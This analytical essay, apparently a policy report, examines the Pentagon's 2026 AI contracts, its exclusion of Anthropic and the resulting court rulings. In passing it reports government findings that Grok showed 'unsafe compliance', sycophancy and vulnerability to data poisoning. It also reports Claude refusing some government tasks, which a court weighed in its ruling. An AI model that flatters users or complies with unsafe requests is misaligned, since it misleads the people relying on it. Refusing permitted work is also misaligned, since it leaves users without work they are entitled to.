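Eight companies joined the classified networks on 1 May. Some news reports say seven, the number in the Pentagon's first press release, but Breaking Defense reported that the department added Oracle later the same day. The current text of the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* lists SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. SpaceX is on the list because it now includes xAI.

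The department did not disclose what each company would supply, saying only that all eight would provide resources to deploy their "capabilities" for "lawful operational use" in two classified environments, Impact Levels 6 and 7. The companies' main businesses give some indication. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have frontier models, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services, and Nvidia designs the chips on which many models run. Reflection is a newer start-up backed by Nvidia.

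Eight signatures therefore do not mean that eight developers gave up limits on their models. Fortune reported that Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon accepted terms similar to Google's, but a company that mainly provides servers or chips gives up much less by accepting them. All four companies on the main cloud contract of 2022 (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) are also among the eight.

In the announcement, the department comes close to stating a preference for permissive vendors. It wrote that American leadership depends on model developers that "enable the full and effective use of their capabilities" in support of the department's missions. Officials also hoped the new deals would push Anthropic to drop its reservations, according to a New York Times report that Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) cited in a letter to Hegseth on 6 July. If so, the Pentagon was using the awards partly to pressure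 Anthropic, which hadn't received one.

Warren asked for the full terms of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical. She also asked whether the department had offered any of the companies language that it had not offered Anthropic, which is the most useful question about the OpenAI amendment. She was puzzled by the award to Reflection, which had not publicly released any AI model, and asked what criteria it had met and whether anyone representing Donald Trump Jr. had discussed the award with officials. Her question is not evidence that anyone did, but a record of performance cannot explain why the department chose a company with no public model.

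### The warnings about Grok

Officials had raised concerns about Grok well before the Pentagon allowed it on classified systems. In November 2024 the NSA reviewed several language models and found security concerns with Grok that it did not find with others, including Claude, according to The Wall Street Journal's *Government Agencies Raise Alarm About Use of Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot* (2026). During the Biden administration, the Pentagon's AI office declined to pursue any use of Grok. Its concerns included weak safety guardrails, training data that was hard to trace and too little adversarial testing by xAI.

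The warnings continued into 2026. A team at the General Services Administration (GSA) found that Grok, without added protections, had "a broader tendency toward unsafe compliance". The agency also considered it too ready to tell users what they want to hear, according to Futurism. People who had reviewed Grok for the government said it was more vulnerable than other models to data poisoning, in which someone corrupts a model by feeding it bad data. At the Pentagon, responsible AI chief Matthew Johnson's team sent memos about Grok up the chain of command. Johnson resigned in February, partly because he thought safety had become an afterthought.

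Most of these accounts come from unnamed people, and the NSA reviewed a version of Grok that was over a year old by the time of the deal. Some officials found Grok useful for playing an adversary in war games. A GSA official said his agency had evaluated the model rigorously and was keeping it on schedule, and the Pentagon called xAI a "national champion". A buyer that wants fewer refusals might not count "unsafe compliance" as a defect. Sycophancy and data poisoning are harder to dismiss, because a model that agrees with an officer's mistakes does not help him choose targets.

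Officials did not consider Grok as advanced or reliable as Claude, according to Engadget's *The US military will reportedly use Elon Musk's Grok AI*. Gregory Allen of CSIS, who worked on the Pentagon's AI strategy, also said the two were not peers across the capabilities that mattered to the department. In March Warren (2026) asked Hegseth what testing the department had done before the deal and whether it had required xAI to fix the problems. In July she complained that the department had still given Congress and the public no meaningful details of its testing and safeguards.

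The Pentagon's decision to admit Grok is the strongest single piece of evidence that it selected for permissiveness. It accepted a vendor with known weaknesses, and four days later it broke with one whose model it rated higher. But the "any lawful use" clause cannot explain why xAI received an award in 2025 with the same $200 million ceiling as its rivals, before the January memo and despite the earlier warnings. A former defence employee told NBC News that xAI was a late addition to the 2025 awards, according to a report that Warren cited.

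### How the replacements compared with Claude

Emil Michael said the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work off Claude by September (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He said Maven Smart System users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them".

No published trial supports these remarks. Speed is an advantage in military work, but a fast model can still give wrong answers. Michael led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the change as an improvement. He did not say which version of Claude the users had compared with the newer ChatGPT. The Pentagon had been phasing Claude out since February, so they may have been comparing a current model with an old one.

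Another official was less favourable about the government's tools, telling Vincent that Claude, which the official pays for at home, does in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official complained mainly about the platform, GenAI.mil, which offers no way to build agents or connect the models to an email inbox, so Claude might have been just as slow there. Warren had asked in July what tests the department uses to compare providers' models for the same task, and the answer would be much better evidence than either anecdote.

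### Whether the most permissive vendors won

Judging by the public terms, xAI appears to be the most permissive of the four labs, followed by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI's place is the least certain, because no outsider has seen its contract. If the Pentagon had rewarded each step towards permissiveness, the classified deals should have come in the order xAI, Google, OpenAI. The actual order was xAI, OpenAI, Google, with one neighbouring pair reversed. Three of the six possible orders are at least this close to the prediction, so a random order would do as well half the time.

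Access to GenAI.mil, the department-wide platform, fits the prediction even less. Gemini had been there since December 2025. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the other two models arrived together on 31 August 2026. Hegseth had announced in January that Grok would be added, so xAI's early acceptance of the clause did not get its model onto the platform quickly.

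The size of the awards doesn't show whether the Pentagon favoured permissive companies. Its AI office gave all four companies the same ceiling (CDAO, 2025), and there are no separate public figures for their classified work. In October the Army chose Amazon Web Services and the contractor World Wide Technology for Project Griffin, a cyber-defence pilot worth a combined $2.6 million, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army Taps AWS, WWT for Project Griffin, AI Cyber Pilot*. A pilot of that size is a poor guide to how the Pentagon treats developers' limits. The rest of the government was evidently not applying the Pentagon's test, since the GSA signed a new discount agreement with Anthropic that month, according to Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal*.

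The usual commercial explanations account for some of the awards but not for the removal of Claude. Capability can help explain why the Pentagon chose OpenAI and Google, but not why it replaced Claude when its own officials expected that to be very difficult. Price is also an unlikely reason, since Amodei had offered to keep supplying Claude at nominal cost during the transition. Security approval was the best predictor of who won contracts before 2026, and it still helps explain the cloud companies' places on the May list. But Anthropic also had that approval, and it was the incumbent with the most classified work.

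Michael says relying on one model was a mistake regardless of what happened with Anthropic, because the leading lab can change from month to month. That is a good reason to sign OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the Pentagon might have signed all three without any dispute. But it does little to justify removing Claude, since a department that wants several suppliers would normally keep the one it already has.

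Political ties are the hardest explanation to rule out. They could have eased xAI's entry, given Elon Musk's connections to the administration and the xAI stock that Michael had held. They explain Google's case less well. Hostility towards Anthropic also affected the outcome, so it is impossible to say how much of the company's loss came from its two limits alone.

The evidence fits better with the Pentagon requiring vendors to accept the clause than with it ranking them by how permissive they were. It admitted companies that accepted the clause, including OpenAI, which says it kept its safety stack, and Google, which reportedly agreed to adjust its filters on request, but not the company that refused. Among the companies that accepted, there is no sign that the more permissive ones won larger awards. They may yet do so, particularly if the Pentagon gives its most sensitive work to the model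 that refuses least, but orders for classified work are largely hidden from the public.

One open refusal among four labs is too little evidence for a general rule. If the Pentagon had dropped one of the four at random, there would have been a one-in-four chance of it being the lab that refused. Stronger evidence is that Hegseth told Anthropic what would happen if it refused, and then largely did it. This shows that the Pentagon was willing to lose a model it valued rather than accept two limits, but not that it would treat a company that refused quietly and had fewer political enemies the same way. Warren asked in July whether negotiations with any other company had failed, and why. If the Pentagon named a company that had kept its limits and lost only the contract, that would help to distinguish the consequences of refusing from those of refusing in public.

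## What the courts allowed, March to December 2026

On 9 March 2026, Anthropic asked two courts to decide whether its losses, which went beyond its own Pentagon contract, were lawful. A federal district court in San Francisco ruled for the company in August. In September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled against it. The courts applied different statutes, and both rulings still stood in early December.

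### Declining to buy, and barring others from buying

If the Pentagon only stopped buying Claude, Anthropic could still sell it to everyone else, and an engineer at Lockheed Martin could still use it to write software for a fighter jet. Barring Claude from contractors' defence work would prevent her from doing so, even if Anthropic's limits had no bearing on her job.

Hegseth's announcement of 27 February went further by forbidding military contractors any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin observed in her March opinion, reproduced in *Anthropic vs DoW Preliminary Injunction Ruling*, that a company using Claude only to run a customer service chatbot could no longer have been a defence contractor. Trump's order to all federal agencies would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website.

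The exclusion claim depends on the difference between declining to buy from a vendor and barring contractors from using it in defence work, because under a bar the vendor also loses customers who had no objection to its limits. If the law let the Pentagon only decline, a vendor could keep its limits and lose only the Pentagon's own business.

The legal line is less firm in practice. Lin noted that the Pentagon has broad authority to choose its contractors, so it could enforce Hegseth's ban by quietly denying new contracts to firms that kept dealing with Anthropic. A firm that lost work this way would struggle to prove that this was the reason.

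### The two statutes

Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. Congress passed the older one, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, because it feared in 2010 that a global technology industry had left military networks open to attack. Pentagon instructions from 2012 described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. The other law, FASCSA, passed in 2018 and words its definition of a supply chain risk differently, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

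| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | FASCSA (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| The risk | An "adversary" may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | A person may "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
| What the law protects | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Information technology more broadly |
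| Steps before a designation | Consultation with officials, a written finding that exclusion is necessary and that nothing less intrusive is reasonably available, and notice to Congress | A similar finding, with notice to the company and a chance to respond, which can come afterwards in an urgent case |
| What the Pentagon may do | Keep the company out of those systems, as contractor or subcontractor | Keep the company's products out of its own purchases and out of contractors' work for it |
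| Who reviews it | Federal district courts, with a possible bar if the government limits disclosure of its reasons | The D.C. Circuit |

Anthropic sued twice because challenges under the two laws start in different courts, as the last row shows. A company notified of a FASCSA exclusion has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit (Hickey 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). A challenge under § 3252 starts in a district court. That law bars court review when the government limits disclosure of its decision, but Lawfare argued that Anthropic had several ways around the bar. In any case, the government filed its whole record publicly.

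Neither definition mentions a vendor's terms of use. To use either law, the Pentagon had to connect Anthropic's limits, or the way the company defended them, to a danger that someone would interfere with the software.

### The California case

On 26 March, Lin issued the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Preliminary Injunction Order*, which barred the agencies from "implementing, applying, or enforcing" the government's measures while the case continued. The order did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and the Pentagon could still move to other suppliers by lawful means. The government appealed but did not ask for an emergency stay, and both sides then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

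On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling without a trial when the parties do not genuinely dispute the important facts. Anthropic won on its retaliation and due process claims, and on its administrative law claims against the Pentagon.

To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary speaker, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could win by showing that it would have done the same anyway. Much of the evidence about motive came from officials' words. Michael's four-page memo, the only analysis behind the designation, cited Anthropic's choice to "publicly spat with DoW" as a reason to distrust the company. Hegseth also announced the penalty on social media before anyone had begun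 the formal process, which Lin thought made little sense except as a way to make an example of Anthropic.

The government asked for the extra latitude that courts give it over the speech of its own employees and contractors. Under this test, a judge weighs the contractor's right to speak against the government's practical needs. Lin held that the test applies when the government ends or refuses a contract, but not when it stops private companies from dealing with each other. The Pentagon therefore has somewhat more legal room, though not unlimited room, to act on a company's speech when it is only choosing a supplier. Lin found that Anthropic would win even under this more lenient test. When she asked whether the government could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, its lawyer would not answer yes or no.

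Lin's due process ruling was based on the government barring Anthropic from federal work without giving it notice of the accusations or a chance to answer them. She thought a chance to answer would have mattered because Michael's memo relied on the belief that Anthropic could disable Claude in the middle of an operation, which the company could readily have corrected. She relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier about Hesai, a company the Pentagon had labelled a "Chinese military company". The appeals court had held that the government must give such a company notice and let it respond before labelling it, unless there is a particular need for urgency.

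Lin read § 3252 as covering covert acts, but Anthropic had stated its position openly. She also found that officials had skipped required steps. Hegseth wrote that nothing less intrusive was available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. His six identical letters to congressional committees also left out an explanation the law requires. Pentagon rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating with Anthropic.

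His reasons also changed during the case. On 17 March he declared that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during a military operation. A week later he wrote only about the danger of future updates. By the summer, the government had conceded that Hegseth had no authority to bar contractors from all commercial dealings with the company.

Anthropic lost outright on one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by ordering every agency to drop the company's products. Lin found that Anthropic had mentioned the relevant procurement laws only in passing, and that a president who exceeds a statute does not automatically violate the Constitution. The loss made little practical difference, because she also found that the Treasury, the State Department and six other civilian agencies had acted unlawfully when they carried out the order.

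She described the Pentagon as "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice", and her ruling did not stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic.

The Pentagon's best answer to that point was that it could stop buying Claude and still receive a product that another company had built with Claude. Lin replied that Michael's memo had not raised this problem and that ordinary rules already restrict subcontracts with companies the government has debarred. But the rule she cited exempts off-the-shelf commercial products, which might include the standard version of Claude. The Pentagon could presumably have banned Claude in its sensitive contracts, so this gap does not show that it needed to call Anthropic a potential saboteur.

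### The D.C. Circuit case

The FASCSA designation stayed in force throughout. In the D.C. Circuit's *Order* (2026) of 8 April, Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused to suspend it while they considered the case, but agreed to hear the case quickly. MeriTalk reported that they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. In excerpts published in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026), the judges said Anthropic's refusal had prompted the designation.

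At the hearing in May, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, said that a government that finds a model unsuitable can decline to buy it without making a damaging declaration about the company (Bloomberg, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, 2026). On 25 September the court ruled against Anthropic, two to one. Katsas, writing for the majority, concluded that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under FASCSA or the Constitution, and that balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

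Much of the case depended on the word "manipulate". Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that Anthropic argued "otherwise manipulate" must mean something done in bad faith, because it follows sabotage and malicious functions in the same list, and that Hegseth had made no finding of malice. The majority held that FASCSA does not require such a finding. The wording gives some support to each side. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, which suggests that it did not mean to require malice for the rest. But if "manipulate" needs no bad intent, it could describe any update that a customer dislikes.

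The majority then had to find that Anthropic could manipulate Claude. The government no longer claimed that the company could change the model after installation, but the judges considered it enough that Anthropic had trained Claude and could in theory supply updates. They cited occasions when Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since resolved those problems. They also gave weight to the company's concerns about the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy.

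The majority accepted the Pentagon's argument that Anthropic's safety restrictions could compromise military operations, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, which relays a Reuters report. Because a supply chain risk finding does not require malice, a vendor's restrictions can count towards one even if the vendor adopts them openly and in good faith. This makes practical sense, because a commander whose software refuses a task during a battle is in the same danger whether its maker was hostile or cautious.

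It is much less clear that Anthropic's two limits created that danger, since they existed only as written terms and the Pentagon tests each version of Claude before using it. The known refusals in the record before Lin came from the commercial model at the public health agency, not from Claude Gov.

The majority agreed that Anthropic had engaged in protected speech and had suffered a serious penalty, but it found "no causal connection" between the two. In its view, Hegseth was responding to the failure of the contract talks. It excused the lack of advance notice on grounds of urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the break. It also noted that Anthropic was later able to respond, and that its response did not change Hegseth's findings.

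The urgency argument is hard to reconcile with the six-month phase-out, during which the Pentagon used Claude in that same war. The majority answered that the government's continued work with Anthropic was limited. A department can reasonably need time to replace a tool it distrusts, but if the Pentagon could safely wait six months, it probably also had time to write to Anthropic and consider its reply.

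Henderson dissented, apparently because she thought Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply chain risk. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse says she argued that Anthropic did meet it. That looks like a mistake, because that position would have been a reason to join the majority on the main question.

### How both rulings can stand

Neither court has authority over the other, and their readings of the statutes do not conflict. A company that openly insists on its terms might not be an "adversary" that could "subvert" a system, as § 3252 requires, but might still be a "person" that could "manipulate" a product under FASCSA. The government took this position before the D.C. Circuit ruled, describing the two designations as "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The D.C. majority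 also distinguished the California ruling by the wording of the statutes.

Their findings about motive do conflict, although Hegseth signed both designations at the same time, after the same dispute. Lin found that Anthropic's speech was a substantial reason for the government's actions, and the D.C. majority found that it was not a reason. They may differ partly because Lin was also judging Trump's ban on all agencies and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which are much harder to explain as security measures. Her account explains the public announcements better, while the majority's fits Hegseth's ultimatum.

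The remaining restriction on contractors is narrower than the one Hegseth announced but still extends past the Pentagon's own purchases. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, companies whose contracts include two standard FASCSA clauses may have to find out where they use Anthropic's products in government work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells them to. The clauses apply to the performance of the contract, and whether they cover a contractor's general office work depends on the case. Contractors can deal with Anthropic in business unrelated to the government, and the FASCSA designation does not stop civilian agencies from buying Claude.

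After Lin's August ruling, a law firm told contractors in an alert on Mondaq that the designation was no longer in effect and that they should reconsider any switch they had made to other models. This was correct for the § 3252 designation, but the FASCSA designation had remained in effect throughout, so a defence contractor that relied on the alert could have breached its obligations.

### The request for a rehearing

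On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the majority had given the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over all contractors without any evidence of hostility or bad motive, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). It also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice that Congress required, and that the ruling conflicted with Lin's and with earlier precedents. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reported that Anthropic warned more broadly in the petition that US companies now risk punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

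The government opposed the rehearing request on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer call such petitions a long shot in general but think Anthropic's has better odds, because one judge dissented and another court disagreed. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, goes further and expects the full court to take the case. He cites three major cases since 2018 in which it reversed rulings that had favoured the executive. A more recent decision is less encouraging for Anthropic. In early December the full court declined to revisit a ruling that had let the administration expand fast-track deportations, according to Lotshaw (2026), in *DC Circ. Won't Rehear Expedited Removal Case*.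 But that case concerned a different area of law, and four judges thought new government disclosures had made its facts out of date, so it is weak evidence of how they would vote here. Public reporting showed no decision on Anthropic's petition by early December.

### What other vendors with limits risk

If the September ruling survives, other vendors have reason to worry, because the majority required so little. Every AI company trains its own models and can offer updates, so each can "manipulate" its product in the majority's sense. OpenAI, which says it controls its own filters, could do so more easily than Anthropic. A vendor that builds its limits into the technology may therefore be more exposed under FASCSA than one that only writes them into a contract.

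Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer extend the point beyond AI. They ask whether a logistics company would be a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, or whether a cloud provider would be one if it threatened to cut off a customer that did not pay. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), calling the precedent troubling and warning of uncertainty for contractors. Its concern is unsurprising because it had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but it also represents companies that sell to the government and would be subject to the rule.

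The reply is that the case rests on facts particular to Anthropic. The majority upheld a decision about a company whose contract talks had failed, whose model had refused some tasks and which had questioned the Pentagon's strategy, days before a war. It did not hold that every vendor that limits how its models are used is a security risk. The Pentagon can also choose whether to designate a company. It did not designate OpenAI, whose contract has limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, or Google, which withdrew from a drone contest. If it punished suppliers for every disagreement, it would have trouble attracting new ones.

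The reply is persuasive as a forecast that designations will stay rare. It is less reassuring to a vendor with its own limits, because most of the facts that set Anthropic apart resulted from having limits and defending them. OpenAI and Google are safe while the Pentagon is content with their contracts. If the Pentagon later asked them to give up their remaining limits and they refused, their talks would have failed as Anthropic's did. Their models, too, have presumably refused some government requests.

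Michael has since described the risk so broadly that it would cover many companies. In a CNBC interview on 20 November, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said Anthropic was a risk because its terms of service did not let the Pentagon do what it needed. He gave bans on weapons development and battlefield management as examples, and asked who was in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers". The talks had ended over two other limits. His complaint makes more sense for weapons manufacturers that buy the ordinary commercial version of Claude, whose terms restrict weapons work. But OpenAI's public terms also had a provision against developing weapons in November 2025, and nobody at the Pentagon has called OpenAI a supply chain risk.

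## What exclusion cost Anthropic and the Pentagon, March to December 2026

Michael gave that interview the day after Anthropic's shares began trading on Nasdaq. The company had just raised more than $81 billion, a record for a first listing, by selling stock at $83 a share, according to Asianet Newsable's *Dario Amodei Says Anthropic Hopes To Achieve Investment-Grade Rating*. Anthropic had clearly survived the loss of a customer. How much it lost in sales is harder to work out, because its revenue was growing so fast that even a few billion dollars less might not show. What the Pentagon lost is harder still to measure. It took seven months to remove Claude from its systems, and kept using Claude in the war with Iran during that time.

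### The contract against the company's revenue

Anthropic's Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million. The company's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing*. The Business Times' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter. It also puts second-quarter growth at 144 per cent, which implies first-quarter revenue of about $4.8 billion.

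| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $200 million as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | $4.6 billion | 4.3% |
| January to March 2026 | about $4.8 billion | 4.2% |
| April to June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 1.7% |
| July to September 2026 | $16.8 billion | 1.2% |

These shares are too high because they assume the Pentagon would have spent up to the ceiling within the period shown. OpenAI's agreement had the same ceiling, and the Pentagon committed about 1 per cent of it at signing. By the third quarter, Anthropic was taking in $200 million in little more than a day.

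Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that contracts with government agencies bring in less than 1 per cent of its annual revenue, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Based on 2025 revenue, that would be less than $46 million from all agencies. The figure may leave out sales to agencies through partners such as Palantir, but even several times as much would be a small part of the business.

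Unlike vendor A in the earlier example, Anthropic had little revenue at stake in its Pentagon contract. It could therefore keep its limits without losing much money, as long as the Pentagon could not damage Anthropic's other sales.

### The threat to the rest of the business

Anthropic estimated in court that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The company had reason to estimate high, because it was asking a judge for emergency relief and had to show serious harm.

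Still, the estimate is believable if it assumes the wider ban that Hegseth first announced. From January to September 2026, 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue came through Amazon and Google, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026). That is about $16 billion of roughly $33 billion. Both cloud companies are Pentagon contractors, so under the wider ban they would have had to choose between military work and selling Claude.

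The formal designation covered only defence work, so they never had to choose. Microsoft's lawyers studied it and concluded that the company could keep offering Claude to every customer except the Department of War, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon informed Anthropic it is a supply chain risk, official says*. Anthropic probably lost much less than it would have if the ban had been as broad as the one announced.

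Few customers or investors are known to have withdrawn from Anthropic. Gamereactor's *Pentagon officially labels Anthropic a supply chain risk "effective immediately"* reported in March that Lockheed Martin had begun to distance itself from the company. This is unsurprising because the Pentagon is Lockheed's main customer, and it does not establish how much Lockheed had been spending on Claude. 1789 Capital, a venture capital firm associated with Donald Trump Jr., reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars because of the dispute. Given its political ties, the firm's decision says little about how other investors reacted, and Anthropic's share sale in November raised well over a hundred times as much as the abandoned investment.

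Anthropic's prospectus contains more general warnings. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that the company says it could suffer "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the court cases end. Customers might delay purchases, decide not to buy or ask for extra protections in their contracts. Anthropic also warned of possible "material revenue losses", according to Mint. Companies list possible harms partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits, so these warnings are not evidence that any particular customer left.

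A second dispute with the government makes the cost of the first even harder to isolate. In June the Commerce Department placed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two of Anthropic's most powerful models, and the company switched them off for all customers to be sure of complying. The department later lifted the restrictions. One software executive told ITPro that customers who had planned for suddenly losing any vendor barely noticed, while everyone else had to scramble. For an ordinary business, losing access to a model was surely more disruptive than a designation that applied only to defence work.

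The White House had also worried that users could get around Fable 5's guardrails, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO*. Within four months, the government had penalised Anthropic twice, once after the company refused to remove limits and once over safeguards that officials considered too weak. A customer who hesitated to depend on Claude in the summer of 2026 could have been reacting to either episode.

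### Growth that would have come anyway

Anthropic's second-quarter revenue was almost 15 times what it had been a year earlier. Nearly 12,000 organisations were spending at least $100,000 a year with the company, up from fewer than 1,000. CNA reports that much of the growth comes from businesses that use Claude to write software and handle office work. Those customers had been arriving in large numbers before the break, so the growth is weak evidence that Anthropic's refusal in February won it business.

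By a rough comparison, Anthropic's revenue grew slightly faster after the break than before it. Between the second quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, it grew by about 82 per cent a quarter on average, and only the last month of that period came after the break. Over the next two quarters it grew by about 88 per cent a quarter. At the earlier pace, third-quarter revenue would have been a little under $16 billion, about $1 billion less than it was.

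The difference is too small to attribute to the dispute, because a new model could easily explain it. The comparison also can't rule out a loss, because Anthropic might have grown faster without the designation. A loss of $2 billion in sales over the first nine months of 2026 would have been only about 6 per cent of its revenue.

Schneier and Sanders guessed in March that the boost to Anthropic's brand might be worth more than the lost contracts. If the publicity brought in just 0.6 per cent of the company's revenue for those nine months, it would match the contract's full $200 million ceiling. They are therefore quite likely right about the contract itself, but their guess leaves out whatever Anthropic lost from nervous commercial customers.

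The evidence on recruitment is thinner. In June, Semafor reported that most of Anthropic's fights with the White House, including the one over autonomous weapons, had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. The reporter gave no figures for this judgement, but it fits earlier speculation that some staff would have resigned if the company had given in.

Anthropic's new shareholders have little power to make it reconsider. Its seven co-founders jointly control a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the stockholder vote, however many other shares the company issues. The Business Times says this control lets Amodei refuse the Pentagon. Most defence start-ups have neither that protection nor $16.8 billion in quarterly revenue, so Anthropic's experience is a poor guide to how refusal would affect them.

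### Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after Hegseth gave his department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. In early March a source told Reuters that the US military was using Claude to support its operations there, probably to analyse intelligence and help with planning, according to The Straits Times. Maven also depended on prompts and workflows that developers had built with Anthropic's technology, so the Pentagon could not simply replace Claude with another model.

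The BBC gave the fullest account of Claude's wartime role on 5 October, in an article MyJoyOnline republished as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*. Analysts used Maven to find and organise satellite images and drone footage, then ran the data through Claude and other language models for tasks such as identifying possible targets. Officials also often used the system to write one-page briefs for their superiors. People familiar with the work described Claude as a critical tool for sorting through vast amounts of information.

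Replacing Claude took longer than Hegseth had ordered. On 8 June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). A week later it announced that it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). In September Michael said that about 90 per cent of classified AI work had moved. The first figure is a share of all AI workflows and the second a share of classified work only, and neither shows how much people relied on the part that remained.

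The six months ended in late August. According to the BBC's sources, the department was still using Claude in late September for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran, and several said it was still widely used. Michael's figure could still be accurate if much of the remaining classified work was in Maven, where one workflow might serve many analysts.

On 5 October, a department official told the BBC that the Pentagon "has ceased the use of Anthropic products", which by implication includes Maven. But on 20 November, when CNBC asked Michael whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he said only that it was not doing so for "war activities", for "supply chain activities" or for the things Anthropic refuses to do, according to Freedom Bunker. That would not rule out office work, research or cyber defence. Michael may have been speaking loosely in a live interview.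 Even so, there is better evidence that Claude has left military operations than that it has left the whole department.

Nobody has published the cost of switching from Anthropic to OpenAI and other suppliers. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told the BBC that the delay showed these models are "not just plug and play" and can be painful to remove. Staff had to rebuild and test their tools during a war, and a former senior official recalled concern about the move.

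In return, the Pentagon got models it could use for any lawful purpose, as part of what it called in June "a diverse suite of AI capabilities". It would have had reason to add suppliers even if Claude had stayed, so the exclusion caused only part of the cost.

In June, Amodei said that using Claude in the Minab school strike would not have crossed Anthropic's limits, which helps to show what the Pentagon gained from removing Claude. He said the company did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike, which is credible because Anthropic cannot see defence users' prompts. According to Amnesty International, 120 of the 156 people killed were children, and Human Rights Watch called for a war crimes investigation.

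The Pentagon was therefore removing a model whose maker accepted its use in targeting, even in this case, which might prove terrible. It gained freedom for two further uses, though Amodei said the restrictions on them had never delayed its work. A commander might still value that freedom for future weapons. The statement could also hurt Anthropic with customers and recruits who admired its refusal, since they may not have realised how much its terms allowed.

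### Mythos and the National Security Agency

A buyer may overlook an AI company's restrictions if its model is good enough. Anthropic's Mythos is the strongest candidate for such an exception. In May, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, Michael told CNBC that Mythos was "a separate national security moment" because it could find and patch security flaws in software, and that the government as a whole was dealing with it. One person familiar with the matter told the BBC that Pentagon employees had used Anthropic's tools, including Mythos models, throughout the dispute.

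This is good evidence that the government wanted the model, but much weaker evidence that a lead in capability outweighs restrictions. Anthropic's two limits have little to do with finding and patching flaws, so the restriction penalty described in the earlier example is close to zero for this work. A better test would be a model that the Pentagon badly wanted for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and could get only from a restrictive vendor, but no such case is known.

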